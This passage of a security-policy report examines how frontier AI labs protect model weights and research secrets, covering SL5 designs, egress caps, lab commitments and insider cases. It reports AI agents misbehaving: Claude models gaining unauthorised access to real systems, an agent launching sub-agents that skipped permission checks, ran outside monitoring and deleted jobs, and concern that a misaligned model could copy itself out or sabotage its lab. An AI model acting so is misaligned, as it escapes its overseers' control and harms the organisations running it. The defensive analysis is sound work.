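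Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That makes it easier to accept a network with no internet connection, which is the basis of their design.

This closed network can join several sites, including an office in San Francisco. The lab sets up weight enclaves inside it, which are groups of machines that hold the weights and do all the work that needs direct access to them, such as training and running the model. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Researchers work on the rest of the closed network and send requests to the enclaves.

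A spy who takes over an engineer's ordinary laptop, the kind of break-in the Microsoft cases suggest a lab should expect, can read the engineer's email. But the laptop has no connection to the closed network, so getting into that network would take a bribed employee, a smuggled device or a compromised supplier. RAND includes access to isolated networks among its 38 attack methods, so a lab can't rely on isolation alone.

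A spy who reaches a researcher's machine on the closed network can question the model, but to copy the weights, a program inside the enclave has to read them and send them out. Enclaves run only programs that have passed testing and carry a digital signature, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. The spy would have to get harmful code through review or steal the key that signs approved programs. Storm-0558's theft of a Microsoft signing key shows that a lab should guard its own signing key as closely as the weights.

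Even if the spy takes over a server in the enclave, the weights still have some protection. AI chips sit inside ordinary servers, which can normally read the chips' memory. Under the standard, the chip must block the server from its memory before decrypting anything and encrypt the results before returning them. It must also check the signature on every piece of code it runs. An intruder might still arrange approved operations in an order that leaks the weights a little at a time. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could check the order of operations as well as each one.

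The last barrier is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. It does not depend on detecting the intruder, so it works even if every other measure has failed unnoticed.

The design also protects against attackers outside the enclave. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic to someone tapping the cable. The rooms are shielded to contain radio signals that equipment gives off by accident, and staff may not bring in wireless devices.

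The design does less against tampering, because an attacker can tamper without a foothold. A state could plant web pages or code that the lab later collects as training data. The standard requires labs to isolate all outside data until they have screened it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. They also worry that a misaligned AI model might try to copy itself out of the lab. Many of the same barriers would hinder this, though the first version of the standard includes no measures specifically against it.

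The standard also calls for chips that nobody sells yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the server's main processor to protect their memory, and commercial chipmakers do not promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. The missing protections take years to develop, so labs have to press chipmakers for them while the next chips are still being designed.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

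RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives up more flexibility to offer a design that engineers could build now. It describes a purpose-built facility for inference, which means running a trained model. Training would have to happen elsewhere.

In their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Steve Comer of RAND and security consultant William Young explain the thinking behind this kind of facility. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps a data centre has to perform, and cut every step and feature it could do without. Their data centre has no networking, runs fixed software, has very few people on site, and tolerates delays and downtime.

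Comer and Young concluded that starting with general-purpose computers and adding security controls "has limited upside". An ordinary server can do thousands of things that a data centre for one model doesn't need, and each is a possible way in. Removing the unneeded features also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, which added controls miss if their designers didn't think of the attack.

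One of the three techniques in RAND's August design is partitioning, which divides the facility into zones so that an intruder who controls the machines in one zone doesn't control the next. For example, the weights can be kept outside the zone that receives users' requests, so that a flaw in that zone doesn't expose them.

The zones exchange data through data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An intruder who takes over the receiving side cannot send anything back through the fibre because that end has no transmitter. But a data centre that runs a model for users must send answers out, and a diode that carries answers can also carry stolen weights. Diodes therefore reduce the routes a thief can use, but the data centre must also limit the rate or content of outgoing data.

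RAND also calls for formal verification of the protocols that connect the zones. Engineers write down exactly what a component should do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, including inputs designed to break it. Testing can check only some inputs. Proofs get much harder as components grow, which is another reason to keep each one minimal. They also cover only the written specification, so they can't rule out a mistake in it or tampering with the chip.

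RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out this kind of facility for most purposes, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. With fixed software, the operator cannot install weekly patches, so it has to leave flaws in place and rely on there being few ways to reach them. A lab that releases a new model every few months would also need a careful procedure for bringing each one into the facility.

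RAND says operators can build these facilities today with proven technology. This seems to contradict its 2024 verdict, but the 2024 report considered models that serve customers over the internet, and the August design mostly gives up that connection. The design is still on paper, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and a prototype as the next step.

US government advice is less strict. A July 2026 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, advises data centres to use encryption, access controls, monitoring and "sometimes physical air-gapping" (isolation from other networks), as quoted in a lawyers' summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The draft covers AI data centres in general. Most of them don't hold anything that a state would spend years trying to steal, so the advice is reasonable for their operators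 but not enough for a frontier lab.

### Setting an egress limit

An egress limit can slow the theft of a model's weights without blocking its answers, because the weights are much larger. Suppose the weights take up five terabytes (40 trillion bits) and the enclave can send out at most 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second. A thief using the whole connection would need 4 million seconds, or about 46 days, to copy them out.

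If the thief first compresses the weights, which Brown and colleagues showed is possible by a factor of 16 to 100, the 46 days fall to about three days at the low end of that range or 11 hours at the high end.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the lab would notice. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance each day of detecting the theft. The thief would then have a 9 per cent chance of finishing undetected if the copying takes 46 days, 86 per cent if it takes three days and 98 per cent if it takes 11 hours. At 10 megabits a second, a lab with this level of monitoring would almost certainly lose its weights to a thief who had got that far.

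For the theft of a fully compressed, 50-gigabyte copy to take a year, a lab would have to cap the enclave's output at about 13 kilobits a second, roughly 800 times lower than before. Even a lab with a half a per cent chance of noticing the theft each day would then have an 84 per cent chance of catching the thief before the copy was complete. The lab would also have time to investigate an odd reading instead of having to react overnight.

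Thirteen kilobits a second is about 260 words of English a second, or 23 million words a day. That could be enough for a few hundred researchers, but a million customers would get only 23 words each per day, so a low cap suits a model that only the lab uses. This difference may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits in 2024. Some called the limits extremely useful and cheap, while others said they were ineffective and would cripple legitimate use.

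Labs can make better use of a small allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, and sending experiment plans to a less capable model outside, which carries them out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text usually compresses better than weights, so a lab that compresses its answers can set a lower cap without losing any answers. The paper also outlines a system in which the most capable model gives very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full text for the user.

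The lowest practical cap depends partly on side channels, the accidental signals that equipment gives off, such as radio waves or changes in power use. An attacker with malware in the enclave could use them to send data past the cap. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studies a related problem, in which inspectors monitor a facility whose owner may be trying to cheat. It finds that security becomes much cheaper if the inspectors tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, five terabytes would take about 250 years to leak, and a copy compressed 100-fold would take two and a half. A lab could probably accept a leak at that rate for a model that will be out of date in a year.

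An egress cap should cover all copies of a model together. If two enclaves hold the same model and each has its own cap, a thief with access to both can take half of the file from each and finish in half the time. A cap on the network also doesn't stop an insider who can connect a portable hard drive to the right machine, and one drive can hold five terabytes. This is why the SL5 designs control devices and visitors so strictly.

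Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. A small model may need a lower cap than a large one. They warn that the method fails if the outputs a lab needs are not much smaller than the weights. That could happen if the lab wants to send video, or if it distils its best model into a very small one that is nearly as valuable.

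### Why research secrets need a different approach

A cap of 13 kilobits a second would delay the theft of a one-kilobyte research secret by less than a second. In a July 2026 RAND report on this problem, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts to identify 44 ways of stealing algorithmic knowledge.

Most of the 44 attacks also apply to weights. Six are new, most of which exploit people: getting an employee to talk, recruiting a former employee, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and watching or listening from inside or outside the building. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals the lab's methods. The experts considered several of the 44 feasible even for amateurs, because they take little skill and depend on the victim's mistakes.

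Weight security mostly works by keeping one large file in a few places and letting people use it without reading it. Neither measure works for ideas. Researchers have to understand a training method to improve it, and they keep that knowledge even after they leave and the lab cancels their logins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an idea that someone could give away in an overheard phone call. The size of an idea doesn't indicate its value, so a lab can't find its most important secrets by looking for the largest files.

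Their main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with access lists. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy on the staff would see only one area of research. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments or do this work from home, and the lab may restrict travel and even provide living quarters on site.

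Dividing a lab into compartments makes a foothold less useful, because a spy who controls one researcher's account learns only what that researcher can access. But it can also hinder research, since many advances come from people who combine ideas from different areas. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets in its answers to another, so a lab has to limit its assistants' access as well as its staff's.

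How much of this is worthwhile depends on how long the secrets last. Some techniques give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor finds them on its own. Outsiders can also sometimes guess a method from how a released model behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might sensibly aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its research ideas. China, for example, has the engineers and data to use stolen ideas but fewer advanced chips, so stealing a frontier model's weights would save it scarce computing power.

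### Cost, timing and doubts about SL5

The only public cost estimate is a rough one by Sella Nevo, who says in a proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He says that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's top-priority operation. He wants the US government to own and run the SL5 facilities in partnership with companies, as it does with its nuclear weapons laboratories and other national laboratories. The government would start with small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. Nevo also proposes a two- to three-year programme to develop the tools.

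A lab that delays security work will probably pay more for it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that AI data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by states and that security costs less if builders include it from the outset. Shielded rooms, for example, are cheap to plan for but expensive to add once the building is full of chips. The SL5 Task Force therefore began with the slow and costly items and left most of the software for later versions of the standard.

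The timetable may still be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its successors on its own. If he is right, that could happen in 2027, at least a year before the earliest date the task force hopes labs could reach SL5.

Labs are most likely to object that the standard would slow research. Engineers could not log in to an enclave to try something out, because every program must first be tested and signed. Enclaves must not connect to each other, and any transfer between them above the cap has to go on encrypted drives. This may rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a lab could carry updates between sites once a day, but nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model.

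Nevo argues in the IFP proposal that a lab that accepts these delays will fall behind competitors that do not. He adds that companies bear only part of the harm from a compromised model. For instance, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a war does the company no harm in peacetime. Both are good reasons for governments to set common requirements. They also make labs unlikely to adopt SL5 voluntarily, even if they could afford it. The delay is less of a burden when it applies only to the few machines that hold the newest model than it would be across a whole company, so the standard allows faster experiments on the rest of the closed network.

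SL5 could also make a lab overconfident. Under the draft standard, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure rooms, whereas a government inspector would do so for classified work. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides any real assurance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the standards data centres commonly use were not written with AI training in mind, so existing certificates don't settle the question either. RAND warned in 2024 that even very thorough security fails if a less protected copy of the weights exists elsewhere. For example, a lab that spends billions on an enclave could still lose the model from a forgotten test server.

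The disagreement among RAND's experts over whether any lab could hold off the strongest states is unresolved, and the standard leaves significant questions open. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encryption can secure long-distance links against such a state, whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. RAND's 2024 analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A government willing to use its police or courts against a lab on its own territory can get in without defeating any of these measures.

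Nobody can directly test whether a lab has reached SL5, because states do not announce their failed attacks. An SL5 facility that has never lost its weights may have stopped several attacks or may never have been attacked. The best available substitute is to have skilled attackers try to defeat the security. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and stolen staff logins.

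A lab can improve its security before there is an answer. RAND places software that prevents direct copying at SL3 and hardware limits on output at SL4. Neither measure needs the chips or the government vetting that SL5 still lacks.

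## Anthropic's published security limits and the December 2026 reviews of two labs

Labs keep most of their progress towards RAND's levels secret, but Anthropic publishes which attackers its defences should stop and which it does not claim to stop.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic protects its more capable models under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which differs from RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), ASL-3 should protect model weights against most criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are "out of scope". So are roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and "sophisticated insiders".

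This last group is larger than its name suggests. It includes any insider who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, and such a person may be an engineer with no skill at spying. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a lab could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic's main safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), records that the exclusion was narrower until May 2025. Before then, the only insiders it explicitly left out were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic explained that it made the change because of the harms it was worried about. It feared that large numbers of people would get help with weapons of mass destruction from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, which are tricks that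 make a model ignore its refusals, than through theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. In AI research, it worried mainly that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model in the same month, so the standard became easier to meet just as it took effect. The reasoning also covers only some harms. A state might want the weights to help it hack or to improve its own models, and a single copy would be enough for either.

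Anthropic's second risk report, in August, kept the exclusions. According to rud.is, it added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet defend against the excluded attackers. Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' networks, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Anthropic expects defending against these attackers to get harder, partly because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and partly because models are improving faster than defences.

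The August report also disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic had no plans to release it and was less confident than before in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Rivals cannot train their own models on Model 2's outputs, so those who want its abilities have more reason to steal the weights. The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic still protects its weights only to ASL-3, although their theft would be "extremely bad".

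### Ten controls, mostly for an intruder already inside

Both risk reports list the same ten controls. Most of them would hinder someone who already has a foothold.

| What the intruder is trying to do | Controls that get in the way |
|---|---|
| Gain a foothold | Staff devices run only pre-approved programs; staff log in with hardware keys that forged websites cannot fool |
| Reach the weights | A second employee must approve access; only approved company devices can log in; powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour; the network keeps sensitive systems separate; sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations |
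| Copy the weights out | A cap on outgoing data; a block on saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's control |
| Any of these | Central logs, which software checks for unusual behaviour |

Requiring a second person's approval is especially useful against stolen accounts. In the earlier example of 30 people with access to the weights, the yearly chance that a forged email fooled at least one was 26 per cent, but the chance that two or more were fooled is under 4 per cent. The second figure would be higher in practice, because an intruder could use the first account to deceive a second person.

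These controls work against all attackers, including those Anthropic leaves out. A state hacker who steals a password still needs an approved device, and a lone insider still needs a colleague's approval. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the controls would hold against an attacker with new flaws to exploit and years to work.

The cap on outgoing data is the control most relevant to a thief who has reached the weights, and Anthropic says little about it. Its February report describes a network-level restriction that makes copying several terabytes slower and easier to notice. The report does not give the maximum speed or say whether hardware enforces the cap, which RAND recommends at SL4.

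Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report, and it did not say which six. This is reasonable, because publishing a weakness would help attackers, but outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, the cap covers every system that holds the weights.

### Why Anthropic will not promise more by itself

The third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations go much further, calling for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could fully automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. For models that could fully automate AI research, they also ask labs to make sure that no insider, including the chief executive, could use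 the model to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's own plan is more modest. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the research threshold, it promises "moonshot" projects to find new ways of securing its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers, and complete logs of critical AI development, which AI would search for threats. Neither promise for the research threshold sets a security level that Anthropic must reach.

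Models may be close to the research threshold. The August report tested how often a model could diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff, and the reported result was 62.8 per cent.

In the post announcing the new structure, Anthropic (2026) said that ASL-3 had proved practical for a company acting alone, but that higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It gave the example of RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was not yet possible. But Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, and RAND did not say the same of SL4, so the example doesn't explain why Anthropic won't commit to SL4 itself.

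Its other, stronger argument is that if a careful lab stops to improve its defences while the others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one loses influence. Nevo makes a similar point about SL5. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not make the weights any more secure in the meantime. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, objects that the change from the previous version broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

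Some of the policy's commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will also delay until it matches them. Neither condition applies in a close race between labs with similar security.

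The policy also says that labs need to protect their weights only against actors outside a "credible" safety regime, so members could stop treating each other as threats. But cyber persistence theory implies that a state would keep trying to steal weights after it joined. The reason for the exemption may be that theft by a state that handles models safely does less harm, which could still be true.

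### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and requires security controls that match each one. It lists types of control instead of using RAND's levels. If a model reached Critical, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security good enough for that threshold.

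In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking abilities. Slowing a release limits misuse by customers but does not protect the model's weights, which are already on the company's servers.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that would substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind recommends these levels for the whole industry.

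Two of the three labs name SL4 as the right level for a model that can do AI research by itself, but neither has promised to reach it unilaterally.

### Two early warnings

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. The hacker took details of those discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff about the breach, but it did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been stolen. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

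The intruder gained a foothold but did not steal weights. But the forum may have held the kind of algorithmic knowledge that an egress limit cannot protect. OpenAI may well have been right about who was responsible, though state hackers try to look like someone else, and the FBI could have checked. After the breach an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

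In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that had studied the labs for the US State Department, found that one lab took the absence of similar Chinese models as proof that nobody had stolen its own. That absence is weak evidence, because a government that uses a stolen model for intelligence work has no reason to release it, and a company that learns from one can publish something that looks different. If the lab thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a state had taken its model, and that a state would keep a stolen model out of sight nine times out of ten, seeing no copy should lower its estimate only to 18 per cent.

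Since then, distillation has made the test even less useful. If a Chinese model resembles an American one, the American lab now has to consider whether the Chinese company trained on its model's outputs instead of copying the weights.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the Financial Times report as placing both below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

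Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what protection against China requires. The difference between SL3 and just under it matters little against a capable state, but more against criminals. In September, Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

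Anthropic disputed the account of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outside assessor can miss defences that the company keeps secret, but it can also miss hidden weaknesses. Earlier in the year a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. If weight security is similar, greater access could lower the rating as easily as raise it.

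The objection also matters less for Anthropic, because the company's own documents support about the same rating. ASL-3 excludes states, as well as insiders whom a lab at SL3 should be able to stop. OpenAI's rating depends more on reviews that nobody outside has seen.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require it. Neither company publishes its security budget, so outsiders cannot measure the mismatch. Still, a lab that warns its models could help cause a catastrophe has less excuse than other companies for weak security.

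The labs are responding to the threat from foreign intelligence services. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), and Paul Nakasone, the former head of Cyber Command, joined its board in June 2024. Their knowledge of how intelligence services work should help a lab decide what to protect first.

### A six-week delay

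On 30 November, four days before the Financial Times story, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models do what people intend). He also said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller experiments would continue.

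Anthropic nevertheless had security trouble that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, with their hacking safeguards switched off for testing, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Nobody stole anything from Anthropic, but the incidents show that a barrier may depend on a supplier's settings.

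The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that the six-week pause would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate doesn't cover the security benefit, which depends on what Anthropic builds during the pause.

In the earlier example, a model with an eight-month lead had a 14 per cent chance of being stolen while it was still ahead. If the same were true of Anthropic's next model and six weeks of security work halved the yearly risk, that chance would fall to about 7 per cent. If the work changed nothing, waiting would only delay the same risk. Anthropic has not published a security level that it must reach before pretraining starts, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the work reduced the risk.

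The delay also does nothing directly for Model 2, whose weights already exist. Only stronger defences, or fewer copies, would protect it.

### Does "out of scope" mean "already compromised"?

A lab that declares state attackers out of scope seems to have accepted that a state will get in and done nothing about it, and this is partly true.

Leaving an attacker out of scope is different from predicting that the attacker will succeed. Anthropic says it cannot give assurance against states, which could be true whether the yearly chance of theft is 2 per cent or 40 per cent. In 2025 it argued that theft would add little to the harms it was then trying to prevent, not that theft was inevitable. That argument was plausible for a model whose main danger was misuse by many people, but it is much weaker for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a government that stole it could use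 it to catch up.

Eight of Anthropic's ten controls would still be useful after an intruder had got past the login page, so the company does prepare for intruders who gain a foothold. It shows less preparation for a state that reaches the weights. The ten controls barely changed on paper between February and August, while Anthropic built a stronger model and AI became much better at hacking. Once a copy of the weights was abroad, none of the ten would help, apart from logs that might show what was taken.

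Acting on the assumption of weight theft would cost far less than reaching SL5. A lab could keep its strongest unreleased model in one place, behind a hardware egress limit. It could also pay outsiders to try to steal a decoy file the same size as the model, and publish how long they took to succeed or be caught. A lab could do all of this without waiting for competitors, though it would slow some researchers.

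One incident in the August report suggests that detection needs the most work. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic noticed only when one of them deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. A spy copying the weights would take care not to delete anything. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such machines.

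## Insider cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the controls they call for

Four recent cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic involved insiders or, in one case, outsiders who gained an insider's access. No one is known to have reached model weights in any of them, and no court has found that a state was behind any of them.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helped graphics chips run AI work in its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about those data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied them to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

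Linwei Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's own network. Google had a system that monitored data transfers, but prosecutors say this method helped him avoid immediate detection. They first counted more than 500 files, and in 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice raised the count to more than 1,000, or only about three a day. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A limit on outbound data sized to catch the theft of model weights would not have flagged these uploads.

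Around June 2022 the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. One of Zhisuan's documents referred to Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which was after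 he signed the statement.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It searched his network history only after that, and found the old uploads 19 months after the first one. Security cameras also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China, to make him seem to be at work. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, and the FBI carried out a search on 6 January.

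At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors had turned company rules into criminal laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government.

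In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding the alleged state role unproven. The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", he wrote in the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganised thief could copy files at Google for almost a year, a trained one working for an intelligence service could presumably do better.

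Ding was sentenced to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Punishment may deter an employee who lives in California better than it deters a hacker in Beijing, though a year in prison is a mild punishment.

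### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025, on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. Prosecutors say he went in on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

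He had allegedly also used a productivity tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. According to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, OpenAI says it reported the device to the FBI and fired him. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed the model weights.

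On 6 November Alfozan pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the plea in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

Prosecutors have not charged him with working for Saudi Arabia, but they raised the connection when they opposed bail. They alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him over WhatsApp for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his release, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). The judge held him in October as a flight risk, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted they "found no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was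 incomplete, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports.

A job offer from a royal is weak evidence of espionage, since governments compete openly for AI engineers. But the suspicion is plausible. In an earlier case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* announced charges that Twitter staff had passed users' private information to Saudi officials.

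### Two routes into Anthropic

AI companies hire data-labelling vendors, outside firms whose workers rate and test models' answers. After an outside tip, Anthropic discovered in April 2026 that a few of these workers had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

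Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors did not reach weights, customer data or the company's core network. Nobody has alleged that a state was involved, but a state could have used the same route. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms, and the vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. The company conceded that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a tester.

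The second route became public in October, when researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

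Neither side suggests that a state was involved. Cathedral's researchers were outsiders, but once an attacker controls software that a company trusts, the company's systems may treat the attacker as a trusted supplier, and vetting employees does not prevent this.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

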